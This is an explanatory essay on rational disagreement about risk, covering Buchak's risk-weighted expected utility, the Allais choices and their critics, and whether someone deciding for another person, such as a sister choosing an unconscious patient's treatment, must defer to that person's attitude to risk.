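# Rational disagreement about risk, and whether those who impose risk on others must defer to their attitudes

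## What does it mean to say that more than one attitude to risk is rational?

Decision theory studies how a person should choose when she is not certain what each option will bring about. Much of it deals with choice under risk, which Stefánsson's *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* describes as choice by someone who knows the relevant probabilities, or at least thinks it suitable to act as if she did. Neoclassical economists use a standard rule both to predict and to prescribe such choices, which is to take the option with the highest average utility, weighting each possible outcome by its probability. If utility measures only how good an outcome is, two people who follow this rule and agree about the probabilities and the value of every outcome must rank their options the same way.

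A growing number of decision theorists find this too strict. They think two such people can rank the options differently because one is more cautious, without either necessarily making a mistake. This claim about rationality leads to a moral problem when one person's choice exposes other people to risk, such as when a relative consents to surgery for someone unconscious or a health ministry decides which treatments to fund.

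### One patient, two treatments

The philosopher Johanna Thoma explains the claim with a medical case in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022). A patient with a life-threatening condition can have one of two treatments. Treatment 1 is certain to shorten her life by 2 years. Treatment 2 has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise won't shorten it at all. Neither treatment changes her quality of life, and she values each of her remaining years equally, so for her, losing 18 years is exactly nine times as bad as losing 2.

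The standard calculation needs two kinds of number. A probability, between 0 and 1, measures how likely an outcome is. A utility measures how much the person values the outcome, on a scale where the sizes of the gaps mean something. Since this patient values all years alike, her utilities can simply be the years lost, with a minus sign. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

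EU = p(o₁) × u(o₁) + p(o₂) × u(o₂) + … + p(oₙ) × u(oₙ)

Treatment 1 has an expected utility of −2. Treatment 2 has an expected utility of 0.1 × (−18) + 0.9 × 0 = −1.8. A patient who cares only about the average outcome therefore chooses Treatment 2, which is better by a fifth of a life-year, or about ten weeks.

Another patient might look at the same figures and choose Treatment 1, because she would rather not risk losing 18 years. Both choices seem intuitively rational to Thoma. If they are, rational choice depends on something besides probability and value, and a theory of rational choice ought to allow for it.

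### Risk-weighted expected utility

The best-known attempt to do so is the work of Lara Buchak, a philosopher now at Princeton. She starts by rewriting the ordinary average. Instead of listing outcomes one by one, begin with the worst and then add the possible improvement on it, multiplied by the probability of getting that improvement. With Treatment 2 the patient gets at least −18, and she has a 90% chance of doing better than that by 18 years:

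EU(Treatment 2) = −18 + 0.9 × 18 = −1.8

Nothing has changed except the arrangement, but the arrangement brings out an assumption. The 90% chance of an improvement counts for exactly 0.9 of that improvement. Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, argues that rationality does not force this on anyone. A person may hold that a benefit she might miss should count for less than its probability, or for more. Buchak therefore replaces the probability with a function of it, r(p), which she calls the risk function. The result is risk-weighted expected utility, or REU. For an option with two possible outcomes the formula is:

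REU = u(worse) + r(probability of the better) × [u(better) − u(worse)]

The risk function must give 0 for a probability of 0 and 1 for a probability of 1, so that an impossible benefit counts for nothing and a certain one counts in full. It must also never fall as the probability rises, since otherwise a person could prefer a worse chance of some benefit to a better chance of the same benefit. Within those limits, the shape is up to the individual. If r(p) = p, the formula reduces to expected utility, and the person is risk-neutral. If r(p) = p², she is risk-avoidant, and the less likely a benefit is, the less it counts relative to its probability. If r(p) = √p, she is risk-inclined, and unlikely benefits count for more than their probability.

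Treatment 1 is worth −2 to everybody, because it has only one possible outcome and so the risk function doesn't affect its value. For a patient with r(p) = p², the formula values Treatment 2 at −18 + 0.81 × 18 = −3.42, so this patient takes Treatment 1. For a patient with r(p) = √p, Treatment 2 is worth about −18 + 0.949 × 18, or −0.92, so this patient takes Treatment 2, and prefers it more strongly than the risk-neutral patient does.

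| Risk function | Weight on the 90% chance of losing nothing | Value of Treatment 1 | Value of Treatment 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r(p) = p² | 0.81 | −2 | −3.42 | Treatment 1 |
| r(p) = p | 0.90 | −2 | −1.80 | Treatment 2 |
| r(p) = √p | 0.95 | −2 | −0.92 | Treatment 2 |

All three patients believe that the chance of harm is 10%, and all three value each year equally. They differ only in the weight in the second column, and a small difference can change the choice of treatment. The two treatments are equally good when r(0.9) is 16/18, or about 0.889, so a patient who gives the 90% chance a weight of 0.88 instead of 0.90 has reason to take the certain loss.

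With more than two outcomes the procedure is the same, climbing from the worst outcome to the best one step at a time. Number the outcomes from worst (o₁) to best (oₙ):

REU = u(o₁) + r(p of at least o₂) × [u(o₂) − u(o₁)] + r(p of at least o₃) × [u(o₃) − u(o₂)] + … + r(p of oₙ) × [u(oₙ) − u(oₙ₋₁)]

Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, works through a case of this kind. Someone with a dull, stable job, worth 4 on her utility scale, could move to a start-up. It may fail (probability 0.2, utility 1), do moderately well (0.5, utility 4), do very well (0.29, utility 6) or succeed amazingly (0.01, utility 7). She is sure of at least 1, and has an 80% chance of gaining at least 3 more, a 30% chance of at least 2 more than that, and a 1% chance of a further 1. Weighting these steps by their probabilities gives 4.01, so a risk-neutral person slightly prefers the start-up.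 With r(p) = p², the weights on the three uncertain steps drop to 0.64, 0.09 and 0.0001, and the start-up is worth 3.1001, so she should stay in her job. With r(p) = √p, it is worth 4.88, so she should move.

Buchak allows all of these because a person who knows how good and how likely each outcome is still has to combine several numbers into one. One way is to take the average, which means holding that what happens in the better cases matters exactly in proportion to their probability. Buchak sees no special reason to privilege this over the alternatives. Someone who wants several things but can secure only some of them has to decide how much importance to give to making sure of a decent outcome and how much to keeping the chance of an excellent one. On her account, the risk function represents that decision.

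### Caution, belief and the value of money

"Risk-averse" has several ordinary meanings, and economists often apply it to anyone who prefers a sure $50 to a coin-flip between $0 and $100. Buchak describes two people with that preference. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob values the second $50 as much as the first, but he would rather have a guaranteed $50 than risk getting nothing. Only Bob's preference comes from his attitude to risk, since Alice's comes from what money is worth to her. If Bob values money linearly and his risk function is p², the coin-flip is worth $25 to him, since 0.5² × 100 = 25.

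In *What Is Risk Aversion?*, Stefánsson and Bradley (2019) use a story from Hansson to show that one pattern of choice can also have two quite different sources, which a theory of practical reasoning ought to distinguish. A professional gambler owns one copy of a book he is fond of and turns down an even chance of having three copies or none. A decision analyst tells him that he must be averse to risk. He replies that he has trained himself out of risk aversion and that a second and third copy would be almost worthless to him.

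Risk attitude also differs from belief. A patient might refuse Treatment 2 because she distrusts the doctors' figures. If she put the chance of harm at 19% instead of 10%, the ordinary average would be −3.42, the same figure that r(p) = p² gives for someone who accepts the 10%. Nobody could tell the pessimist from the cautious patient by this choice alone, but a second choice would distinguish them. If each is offered a ticket that pays a prize if that same unlikely event occurs, the pessimist gives the prize a weight of 0.19, the probability she assigns to the event. The cautious patient gives it a weight of 0.1², or 0.01, because the event is now the good case and she gives extra weight to the worse case.

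In this literature, a risk attitude is how much weight a person gives to worse possible outcomes relative to better ones, over and above their probabilities and values. In Stefánsson and Bradley's example, Ann will pay up to $5 for an even chance of $10, while another person with the same beliefs and the same valuation of money will pay at most $3. If expected utility is the right rule and utility measures value, Ann and the other person cannot both be rational. Buchak's rule allows both to be rational. If value increases linearly with money for both of them, r(0.5) is 0.5 for Ann and 0.3 for the other person.

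These comparisons assume that one can find out how much a person values outcomes without looking at how she gambles. Health economists often try to do this, usually measuring value in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), which count a year in poor health as some fraction of a year in good health. As Thoma notes, most practical methods set the fraction by asking people to compare states of health under certainty, for instance by asking how much lifetime they would trade for better health. Another method, the standard gamble, uses risky choices instead, and it is sound only if people are risk-neutral. Suppose a patient is indifferent between living with some illness and a treatment with an 80% chance of full health and a 20% chance of death. The standard gamble assigns life with the illness a value of 0.8. If her risk function is p², the right figure is 0.64, and the standard gamble gives a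 higher one because it does not correct for her aversion to risk.

Some philosophers doubt that there is any value to measure apart from preferences. They treat utility as a number constructed from a person's choices, and Buchak thinks this is the more common view among philosophers today. She does not need to refute it, because her theorem shows that if a person's preferences meet certain conditions, they determine the person's probabilities, utilities and risk function separately. Even someone who starts from preferences can therefore distinguish the three.

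### Two other ways to make room for caution

We can also represent the patient who takes Treatment 1 without Buchak's formula, by staying within expected utility theory and changing the utility function. If no loss still has a utility of 0 and the loss of 18 years a utility of −18, Treatment 2 still has an expected utility of −1.8. If the loss of 2 years now has a utility of −1.5, Treatment 1 has the higher expected utility. But this patient values every year equally, and these utilities no longer reflect that. They combine how she values years with how she feels about risk. Thoma sees it as an advantage that this approach keeps the axioms of expected utility theory, though for the same reason it cannot represent some common cautious preferences, such as those in a famous pair of choices devised by Maurice Allais. *Pure Risk* (2026) describes a proposal by the economists Alaoui and Penta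 that splits the utility function into a pure attitude to risk and the value of additional wealth under certainty.

Stefánsson and Bradley take a different approach, in which a person can have desires about chances as well as about outcomes. She may value each extra dollar equally and still want a 50% chance of $100 less than she wants $50. On this view, the patient who takes Treatment 1 considers a 10% chance of losing 18 years more than a tenth as bad as losing them for certain. Classical expected utility theory excludes this, because it treats a 10% chance of an outcome as worth exactly a tenth of the outcome's value. *How Valuable are Chances?* (Stefánsson and Bradley 2015) argues that rationality does not require this exclusion. Its main argument, which they repeat in 2019, is that someone who cares about having had a chance, even after she knows how things turned out, has an unusual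 value but is not inconsistent.

Paul Weirich also allows people to care about risk for its own sake, but he counts it differently. In *Risk as a Consequence*, Weirich (2016) argues that a broad evaluation of an option should include its riskiness among its consequences. Under the rule in *Evaluation of an Act*, an act's utility is its expected utility leaving risk aside, plus the (usually negative) utility of the risk itself. If risk does not lower the utility of Treatment 1, the patient should choose it whenever her dislike of Treatment 2's riskiness lowers that treatment's utility by more than 0.2 of a life-year.

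These theories differ over what a risk attitude is. Buchak holds that it is a way of pursuing what one wants, distinct from both beliefs and desires. Stefánsson and Bradley find that hard to understand. Bob would rather be in a world where he has $5 than one where he has a bet worth $5 on average, and he acts to bring that about, which looks to them like a desire. They seem to be right that Bob wants something here, although Buchak could answer that he wants the safe $5 only as a means and would no longer care about the safety once he had the money.

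The theories also differ in which attitudes they permit. Buchak allows both risk aversion and risk seeking. Weirich, by Thoma's account, allows different degrees of aversion but rules out risk seeking. One person may also have different attitudes to different kinds of risk. Stefánsson and Bradley imagine a gambler who goes by average winnings in the casino but takes no chances with his health, and *Pure Risk* cites a large empirical literature showing that attitudes vary between domains. A single risk function for the whole person does not capture this variation. It is enough in the treatment case, where only years of life are at stake, but "her attitude to risk" will sometimes be short for "her attitude to risks of this kind".

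### Rational attitudes and reasonable ones

We can permit more than one attitude to risk without approving of every attitude. The conditions on the risk function are weak, and some strange functions satisfy them. For example, r(p) = p¹⁰⁰⁰ starts at 0, ends at 1 and increases throughout, but it gives a 90% chance practically no weight. A patient with this function values Treatment 2 at almost exactly −18, as if the harm were certain, and would accept a certain loss of 17 years to avoid the treatment.

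Buchak deals with such people by distinguishing two senses of "rational". In decision theory's traditional sense, an attitude is rational if it is coherent, meaning that it doesn't contradict the person's other attitudes. This is a low bar for values and beliefs as well as for attitudes to risk. A person can coherently prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on her finger, or think it likely that a mad scientist controls the finger's movements. Buchak calls such attitudes unreasonable because the person fails to appreciate what matters or what the evidence supports.

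Buchak's example for risk is a woman who gives up many good things by always staying at home, because she considers the risk of a car accident too great. Her preferences are coherent, so she is rational in the decision theorist's sense. But she puts too much weight on the worst case and too little on all the others, and most people would call her unreasonable. A reasonable attitude to risk must be coherent and also fall within the range that others can accept as sensible. Buchak thinks this range is wide, though somewhat narrower than the range of rational attitudes. She admits that it may have no precise edge, and as with beliefs and values, she can identify clear cases on either side but can't draw the line. This is tolerable in a theory of what a person may do with her own life, but more awkward if someone else's safety depends on where the line falls.

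The permissiveness thesis is that *more than one risk attitude is rational, with the probabilities and the values of outcomes held fixed*. If it is true, then in some choices the probabilities a person assigns and the extent to which she values each outcome do not settle what she should rationally choose. The choice between the two treatments is meant to be an example. The thesis leaves open how many attitudes are rational, and it does not depend on Buchak's formula in particular. It also does not follow from the fact that people's attitudes to risk differ, as they seem to, at least in medicine. Philosophy and Medicine's *Should doctors take more risks when treating risk seeking patients?* reports evidence, drawn from work by Nicholas Makins, that some patients are cautious and others more willing to take risks. A philosopher who takes utility to measure value, and who thinks that everyone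 ought to maximise its expectation, can accept all of this evidence and still say that the patient who takes Treatment 1 has made a mistake.

Suppose, though, that the patient has made none and is now unconscious, so her sister has to decide. The sister accepts the doctors' figures, knows that the patient values each year of life equally, and does not want to substitute her own values. She would take Treatment 2 for herself without hesitation, but she is fairly sure that the patient would have taken Treatment 1. If only one attitude to risk were rational, the probabilities and the patient's values would determine what the sister should do. If the permissiveness thesis is true, she also needs to choose an attitude to risk, which could be her own, the patient's, or perhaps one that anybody ought to adopt when someone else's life is at stake. Buchak (2026) was still refining her answer in a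 conference talk this July, in which she connected the problem with the fair distribution of benefits and burdens among people.

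## Is it true that rationality permits different attitudes to risk?

Buchak's argument for the permissiveness thesis has three premises: a person's values and probabilities do not by themselves rank her options, averaging is only one way to combine them into a ranking, and nothing in the idea of taking means to one's ends requires averaging.

That idea does require something weaker, which *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran 2026) connects with a condition called stochastic dominance. Under this condition, a rational person prefers one option to another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some level. Buchak's rule satisfies this condition as long as the risk function always rises with probability, because every improvement in the chances then makes an option more valuable.

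The first two premises are hard to deny, so the argument depends on the last. Buchak supports it by analogy, arguing that rational people can differ in their desires and beliefs, so they should also be able to differ in how they combine them. The analogy lends the premise some support but doesn't settle it, because rationality may constrain the step from beliefs and desires to choices more than it constrains the beliefs and desires themselves. Defenders of expected utility also have an argument for averaging. They start from conditions on preferences that each look compelling, and prove that anyone who meets all of them maximises expected utility. The condition that matters most here is the sure-thing principle, and the best-known challenge to it is the pair of choices that Maurice Allais published in 1953.

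### The Allais choices

A lottery has 100 numbered tickets, and the organiser draws one at random. Four options pay as follows:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| B | $0 | $5M | $1M |
| C | $0 | $5M | $0 |
| D | $1M | $1M | $0 |

People who choose between A and B and then, separately, between C and D commonly take A and C. A guarantees them a million, and a 10% chance of five million doesn't seem worth even a small risk of leaving with nothing. With either C or D they will probably leave with nothing anyway, so they may as well accept slightly worse odds for the much bigger prize in C.

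The sure-thing principle forbids this pattern. It holds that if two options give the same result in some event, that result should not affect the choice between them. Tickets 12–100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D. If we ignore those tickets, A is identical to D, and B is identical to C. So anyone who prefers A to B should prefer D to C.

Expected utility theory gives the same verdict whatever the prizes are worth to her. Preferring A to B requires

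0.11 × u($1M) > 0.10 × u($5M) + 0.01 × u($0)

and preferring C to D requires the reverse. No utilities satisfy both.

REU allows the pattern. Let $0, $1M and $5M have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and let r(p) = p². Option A is worth 1. Option B offers a 99% chance of at least the first unit of utility and a 10% chance of the second, so it is worth 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901, slightly less than A. Option C is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02, and D is worth 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121, so this person prefers A to B and C to D. Ticket 1 matters more in the first choice because raising the chance of a prize from 99% to 100% adds 0.0199 to its weight, while raising it from 10% to 11% adds only 0.0021. With this risk function and $1M at 1, the pattern appears whenever $5M has a utility between 1.21 and 2.99.

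Buchak cites a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin that makes it difficult to attribute everyday caution to the falling value of extra money, as expected utility theory does. Suppose an expected utility maximiser, however rich or poor she is, turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. If an extra dollar never becomes more valuable to her as she gets richer, she must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large. Many people would refuse the small bet, but hardly anyone would refuse every version of the large one.

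None of this makes the Allais choices rational, and they may be less common than philosophers tend to suggest. Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, describes two experiments by MacCrimmon in which about 40% of subjects made them. More subjects, 80% in one experiment and 50% in the other, picked the reasoning behind them as the more logical of two prepared answers. In a small study by Oliver with health outcomes in place of money, 14 of 38 people showed the pattern. Of the seven who explained both choices, two seemed to give extra weight to the worse outcomes, two seemed to react to a shifting sense of what they stood to lose, and three seemed to do both. The philosopher James Joyce attributes the Allais choices to a shifting sense of what one stands to lose, and he and Buchak both consider reacting to it irrational. The choices alone are therefore weaker evidence for the permissiveness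 thesis than the fact that some people make them for a reason that still looks sensible after they have thought about it.

### What it costs to give up the sure-thing principle

Briggs (2015), in *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, argues that people with such preferences do badly when they make choices in sequence. The lottery is enough to show how this happens to Briggs's cautious character, Rhoda, who has r(p) = p².

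Rhoda prefers A to B. Before she chooses, a friend offers to tell her whether the winning ticket is among the first eleven, and to give her a small present, worth 0.001 on her utility scale, if she listens. If she learns that the ticket is among the eleven, A is still worth 1 to her, but B becomes a 10-in-11 chance of 2, which she values at about 1.65, so she will take B. If the ticket is not among the eleven, A and B both pay a million. Rhoda can foresee this, so she values listening at 0.9911, the value of B plus the present, and refusing to listen and taking A at 1. She therefore turns down free information and a free present. But if she had listened and then taken A, she would have had the million and the present whichever ticket won.

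Buchak's reply in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* depends on what a person is over time. If Rhoda is one agent who can settle on a plan and keep to it, she can listen, take A and end up better off. If she is more like a series of agents, each choosing for herself, her earlier self cannot choose the better plan because she can't make her later self carry it out. Similarly, two people can reach a result they both like less than another, even though neither chose irrationally. Buchak concedes that a defender of REU cannot treat Rhoda's later choices as outside her earlier self's control and also hold that rationality governs the person over time.

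The first answer seems better, since people do make plans and keep them. But if Rhoda learns that the ticket is among the eleven, it requires her to take an option she values at 1 over one she now values at 1.65. An expected utility maximiser never has to bind herself like this. That is an advantage of expected utility, but it proves Rhoda's preferences irrational only if a rational person must never need resolve to keep a plan.

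### Describing the outcomes differently

Another objection is that Rhoda's preferences are rational but don't require a new theory. In *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, Pettigrew (2015) claims that the orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's can if outcomes are described in more detail, a method he also sets out in his blog post *Buchak on risk and rationality III*. Winning a million through a safe option and winning it through a risky one then count as different outcomes, which Rhoda may value differently.

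Pettigrew derives the new utilities from the old ones and the risk function. He takes the weight that REU gives to a prize in a particular option, divides it by the prize's probability, and multiplies the result by the prize's old utility. In option B, the million has a weight of 0.9701 and a probability of 0.89, so a million won through B gets a utility of 1.09. Five million won through B gets only 0.2. The probability-weighted average of the new utilities is 0.89 × 1.09 + 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.9901, which is Rhoda's value for B.

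Pettigrew finds this natural, because a cautious person cares about how sure she was of getting what she got. He compares her to someone who thinks a death worse if she causes it herself, who also values an outcome partly by the act that produced it. But in this example Rhoda values winning five million through B less than winning one million through B, which is strange for someone who would love to be rich. Buchak raises this oddity and a more serious one. Utility scales have no natural zero, so subtracting 2 from all of Rhoda's original utilities should change nothing. Yet under Pettigrew's method, the utilities of the million and the five million in B then become −1.09 and 0, which makes the five million the better outcome. Her preferences among the options have not changed, so the new utilities do not track any stable fact about which result she prefers.

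Pettigrew's deeper reason for wanting averages is that he thinks the value a person gives an option should be an estimate of how good its outcome will be. Buchak illustrates his argument with a coin toss. A bet on heads or on tails pays 100 if it wins and 0 if it loses, and not betting pays 50. An expected utility maximiser values all three options at 50, while Rhoda values each bet at 25. The maximiser's squared errors add up to 5,000 and Rhoda's to 6,250, whichever way the coin lands. Buchak answers that ranking options by how well they serve one's aims is a different task from estimating results. She adds that Rhoda minds errors about bad outcomes more than errors about good ones, so this measure of error presupposes equal weighting, which Rhoda rejects.

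Even if Pettigrew is right, the patient who took the certain loss of two years is still rational, and the disagreement is only about how to describe her. On his account, she and the risk-neutral patient value the finely described outcomes differently, so strictly speaking they no longer illustrate the permissiveness thesis, which holds those values fixed. Calling this a difference in values hardly helps the sister who has to choose for her, because the sister must still decide whether to act on it.

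### The rest of a person's life

Someone who wins a million dollars may still fall ill or lose the money in a lawsuit, so even option A is a gamble over the lives that might follow. Under expected utility theory, we can ignore this because we can replace a gamble within a gamble by its average utility. We can't make that replacement under REU, because lumping outcomes together changes how spread out they are. Thoma and Weisberg (2017) therefore recalculate the Allais choices in *Risk writ large* with the rest of life included.

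Thoma and Weisberg replace each prize with a bell curve centred on its old utility, with a standard deviation of 0.2. This adds only a little uncertainty, since someone who expects it is still more than 99.9999% sure that life without the million will turn out less well than she would normally expect life with it to be. With r(p) = p², A is now worth about 0.887 and B about 0.900, so Rhoda takes B. She still takes C over D, so her choices match those of an expected utility maximiser with the same utilities. Thoma and Weisberg then try risk functions from p¹ to p¹⁰ and find none that restores the Allais pattern. Some do if the standard deviation is 0.1, but nobody is that close to certain about how life will turn out. They also consider p² quite extreme already, since a person with that function who values money linearly refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $299.

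Buchak replies that bell curves are the wrong shape because a million dollars makes the worst lives much less likely. Most of the probability should sit near a high value, with a thin tail of misfortune below it. With tails like this, and a smaller gap in value between one million and five, the risk function p² gives the Allais pattern again at more believable levels of uncertainty. She admits that these figures are speculative. She also replies that people take the million at face value, as they are supposed to in a thought experiment, and that REU captures the reasoning they then use.

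This second reply is a better defence of the thesis than of REU's usefulness in real decisions. But the Allais choices are unusually easily disrupted by background uncertainty, because they depend on the difference between 99% and 100%, which even a little uncertainty blurs. The choice between the two medical treatments is less sensitive to it. Suppose we add bell-curve uncertainty, with a standard deviation of ten years, to the patient's remaining life under either treatment. For r(p) = p², the value of an option is the average of the worse of two independent tries, which is about −7.6 for Treatment 1 and −8.2 for Treatment 2. The gap narrows from 1.42 life-years to about half a year, but the cautious patient still chooses Treatment 1.

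Thoma raises a related objection about small gambles, which people face repeatedly. Suppose someone with r(p) = p² values money linearly and can take a bet with an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $200. The bet is worth −$25 to her, so she refuses it. A package of two such bets is worth −$12.50, but a package of three is worth about $9 and a package of a hundred about $4,150. If she thinks of each bet as one of many she will face in her life, she should accept nearly all of them, just as a risk-neutral person would. REU then fails to justify much of the everyday caution that made it attractive.

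The objection seems right about everyday bets. It is much weaker when one choice could take away a large part of someone's life, because there may be no later gambles of similar size to offset a loss. So cautious and risk-neutral people may hardly disagree about small matters but still disagree about large ones, where a choice made for somebody else matters most.

### How far the permission extends

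If more than one attitude to risk is rational, how extreme can a rational attitude be? A person who considers only the worst possible outcome violates stochastic dominance, because she gives no weight to improvements in any other outcome. Easwaran shows how she can still put the worst outcome first without this defect, by letting the risk function go to infinity instead of stopping at 1. With r(p) = −log(1 − p), for example, every outcome above the worst has a finite positive weight, while the worst has an infinite one. An option with a better worst outcome is then preferred whatever the other outcomes are, but if two options have equally bad worst outcomes, the preference between them depends on the rest.

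A patient with this attitude would give up two years for certain to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of losing eighteen. Easwaran's rule violates two of the axioms behind Buchak's theorem, so a defender of REU can still reject it. But Easwaran argues that the rule respects Buchak's own idea of means and ends, which requires every improvement to count for something. If he is right, that idea rules out very little, and REU's defenders must rely mostly on the vaguer notion of a reasonable attitude to exclude absurd caution.

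### If only one attitude is rational

A philosopher could also hold that people may take risks as they like with their own lives but must be risk neutral in moral choices. Thoma, in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, cites Zhao as arguing for risk neutrality in the moral context. That conclusion is compatible with the permissiveness thesis. It is a form of the required view, on which everyone must use one particular attitude to risk when choosing for others, whatever they may do for themselves.

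The thesis that rationality permits different attitudes to risk remains plausible but unproven. Its critics have shown that caution can leave people worse off, sometimes in ways they could foresee, but they have not shown that cautious people contradict themselves. Someone may still find the sure-thing principle more convincing than any of the examples against it, and conclude that risk neutrality about value is the only rational attitude.

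Even if the unconscious patient's sister concluded that rationality requires risk neutrality, she would still have a problem. The permissive view, which lets her use any rational attitude, would leave her only risk neutrality. But as Thoma notes, people who deny that rationality permits different attitudes to risk still have to choose between a fixed attitude and deference. The sister would think Treatment 2 correct and the patient's preference for Treatment 1 a mistake, and would have to ask whether she should correct that kind of mistake on the patient's behalf. If the patient had believed something false about a drug, the sister would presumably go by the facts. If the patient had clearly refused the drug for a poor reason, the sister might think herself bound by the refusal. It is not obvious which of these cases a mistaken attitude to risk resembles. If rationality does permit different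 attitudes, neither sister has made a mistake, which may seem to imply that the one who decides may use her own attitude.

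## Does it follow that a decision-maker may use its own attitude for others?

The argument for that conclusion is that more than one attitude to risk is rational, and that someone who chooses with a rational attitude, and gets the probabilities and the values of the outcomes right, does not choose irrationally. On this argument, the sister may use her own attitude and pick Treatment 2.

The premises are about what rationality forbids, but the conclusion is about what morality allows. Suppose a trustee looks after a client's pension. The client values every dollar equally, and the trustee accepts this when he decides for her, but his risk function is √p. He finds a bet with an even chance of doubling the pension or losing all of it. He gives the chance of doubling a weight of √0.5, or about 0.71, so he values the bet at about 1.41 times the pension. He has the odds right and his preferences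 are coherent, but few people would infer that he may place the bet. Perhaps he may not because the client would object, or because trustees ought to be careful with other people's money. Both explanations are moral, and the permissiveness thesis neither implies them nor rules them out.

The argument therefore needs another premise, such as the claim that morality lets whoever is deciding choose among rational attitudes. Thoma, in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, sees some support for this as a default. If the sister owes no deference to the patient's attitude, there is a prima facie case for giving her the same freedom that people have when they choose for themselves. Other moral reasons might still narrow the range of attitudes she may use. The default also looks weaker for the sister than for the patient, who is entitled to gamble with 18 years of life partly because those years are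 her own.

### Three answers

Thoma sorts the possible answers into three kinds. On the permissive view, a decision-maker may use any rational attitude, including her own. On the required view, everyone must use one particular attitude. On the deferential view, someone choosing for another person must use that person's attitude if she knows it. If she doesn't, she must take reasonable steps to find out and then use her best guess.

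Under one version of the required view, a decision-maker must be risk-neutral, and under another, as cautious as a reasonable person could be. The table applies each view to the two treatments, first for a patient who would choose Treatment 1 for herself and then for one who would choose Treatment 2.

| View | Cautious patient | Risk-neutral patient |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | Either treatment | Either treatment |
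| Required: risk neutrality | Treatment 2 | Treatment 2 |
| Required: greatest reasonable caution | Treatment 1 | Treatment 1 |
| Deferential | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |

The unconscious patient's case falls in the first column. There, her sister may choose Treatment 2 only under the permissive view or the demand for risk neutrality. The third row is based on the assumption that some reasonable attitude is cautious enough to favour Treatment 1.

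Thoma also allows for intermediate positions, and the right answer may depend on what is at stake. For example, the sister might have to defer to the patient when years of life are at stake, but not when deciding how to invest her savings.

### Caution on one's own watch

Buchak finds it intuitive that we must defer to another person's attitude to risk when we know it. Luc Bovens (2014), in *Concerns for the Poorly Off in Ordering Risky Prospects*, finds it reasonable not to defer, and gives the best argument so far for the permissive view.

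Bovens starts from how decent people react when a gamble goes wrong. Someone who gambles with her own welfare and loses can accept the result because she took the risk herself, but she finds it much harder to get over losing a gamble with somebody else's welfare. Bovens concludes that she may, but need not, choose more cautiously for others than they would choose for themselves, even if they are fully informed and ideally rational. She could admit that she would take the risk in their place and still refuse to take it for them, because she does not want such a bad outcome to happen on her watch.

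He directs the argument against Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve, who think a social planner has strong reason to follow a person's own rational preferences about risk. Suppose someone faces an even chance of 16 or 4 units of utility and is indifferent between that and a certain 10. For Otsuka and Voorhoeve, the planner should not rank the certain 10 higher. Bovens allows the planner to value the gamble at less than 10. In his example the planner averages the square roots of the two utilities and squares the result:

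(0.5 × √16 + 0.5 × √4)² = 9

Bovens's utilities already include the person's own attitude to risk, so the planner's caution comes on top of hers.

We can apply the same formula to a risk-neutral patient with the two treatments. Bovens sets the worst outcome, losing 18 years, at 0, so losing 2 years counts as 16 and losing none counts as 18. To the patient, Treatment 2 is worth 0.9 × 18 = 16.2, slightly more than Treatment 1. To Bovens's planner, Treatment 2 is worth (0.9 × √18)² = 14.58, so the planner may give her Treatment 1. A value of 14.58 on this scale equals a loss of 3.42 years, the same loss that Buchak's formula gives for a patient with r(p) = p².

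Bovens's later paper *The Ethics of Making Risky Decisions for Others* applies the idea to childbirth. In a study by Johnson and Rehavi, mothers who were not doctors had more unscheduled caesareans than mothers who were. Bovens suggests that an obstetrician treating another doctor sees herself as carrying out the patient's decision, and so adopts the patient's attitude to risk. With other mothers, the obstetrician makes the decision herself and chooses a caesarean sooner, because it is often the less risky option.

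This is a doubtful explanation of the figures. Obstetricians earn more for caesareans, and Bovens notes that the difference in the figures disappears in hospitals where they receive a fixed salary. The example is more useful for illustrating the moral distinction between making a decision for someone and carrying out the decision she would make. But Bovens assumes that the other mothers, if fully informed, would share the doctors' attitudes to risk. If they wouldn't, a woman without medical training may get more caution than she would want because she isn't in a position to decide for herself.

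Thoma asks what the decision-maker's feelings are supposed to contribute. If guilt is a bad thing that might happen, it is natural to count it among the outcomes. Suppose the sister is choosing for a risk-neutral patient. Treatment 2 is better by 0.2 of a life-year on average, but it goes wrong one time in ten. Her guilt would have to count for more than 2 years of the patient's life to make Treatment 1 the better choice, and she would then no longer be choosing purely on the patient's behalf. Bovens also wants to make a claim about attitudes to risk, and adding another bad outcome would not support that claim.

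Thoma therefore reads the feelings instead as a sign that the choice of attitude belongs to the person who has to answer for the result. But then it is unclear why that person may only be more cautious than the patient and never bolder. The unconscious patient's sister could say that Treatment 1 takes two years from the patient for certain, that nine times out of ten the patient could have kept them, and that she could not bear to have given them up. Thoma imagines a similar case, in which someone deciding for a person in great need could not bear to deny that person her only chance of a decent life.

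Bovens might reply that good people suffer more from causing a bad outcome for someone else than they enjoy causing a good one. This favours caution. But if it shows that harm to others deserves extra weight, it seems to give every decision-maker a reason to be cautious, including those who feel no dread. The argument then moves towards the view that caution is required.

The same thing happens when Bovens discusses another case from Otsuka and Voorhoeve. Parents must choose a home before they know whether their child will have a disability, and the chances are even. If she does, her life will have a utility of 0.1 in town and 0 in the country. If she doesn't, it will be 0.8 in town and 1 in the country. The country is better on average (0.5 against 0.45), and Otsuka and Voorhoeve think the parents of an only child should move there. Bovens thinks they may choose the town. He adds that if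 there were two children and both turned out to be disabled, they could reasonably complain that their parents should have given more weight to the bad case. If that complaint is sound, parents who choose the country do something wrong, so caution is required and not merely permitted.

The argument from one's watch therefore supports, at most, letting a decision-maker be more cautious than the person they are choosing for. It doesn't support letting the sister in the original case use her own attitude, because she is bolder than the patient.

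### How people choose for others

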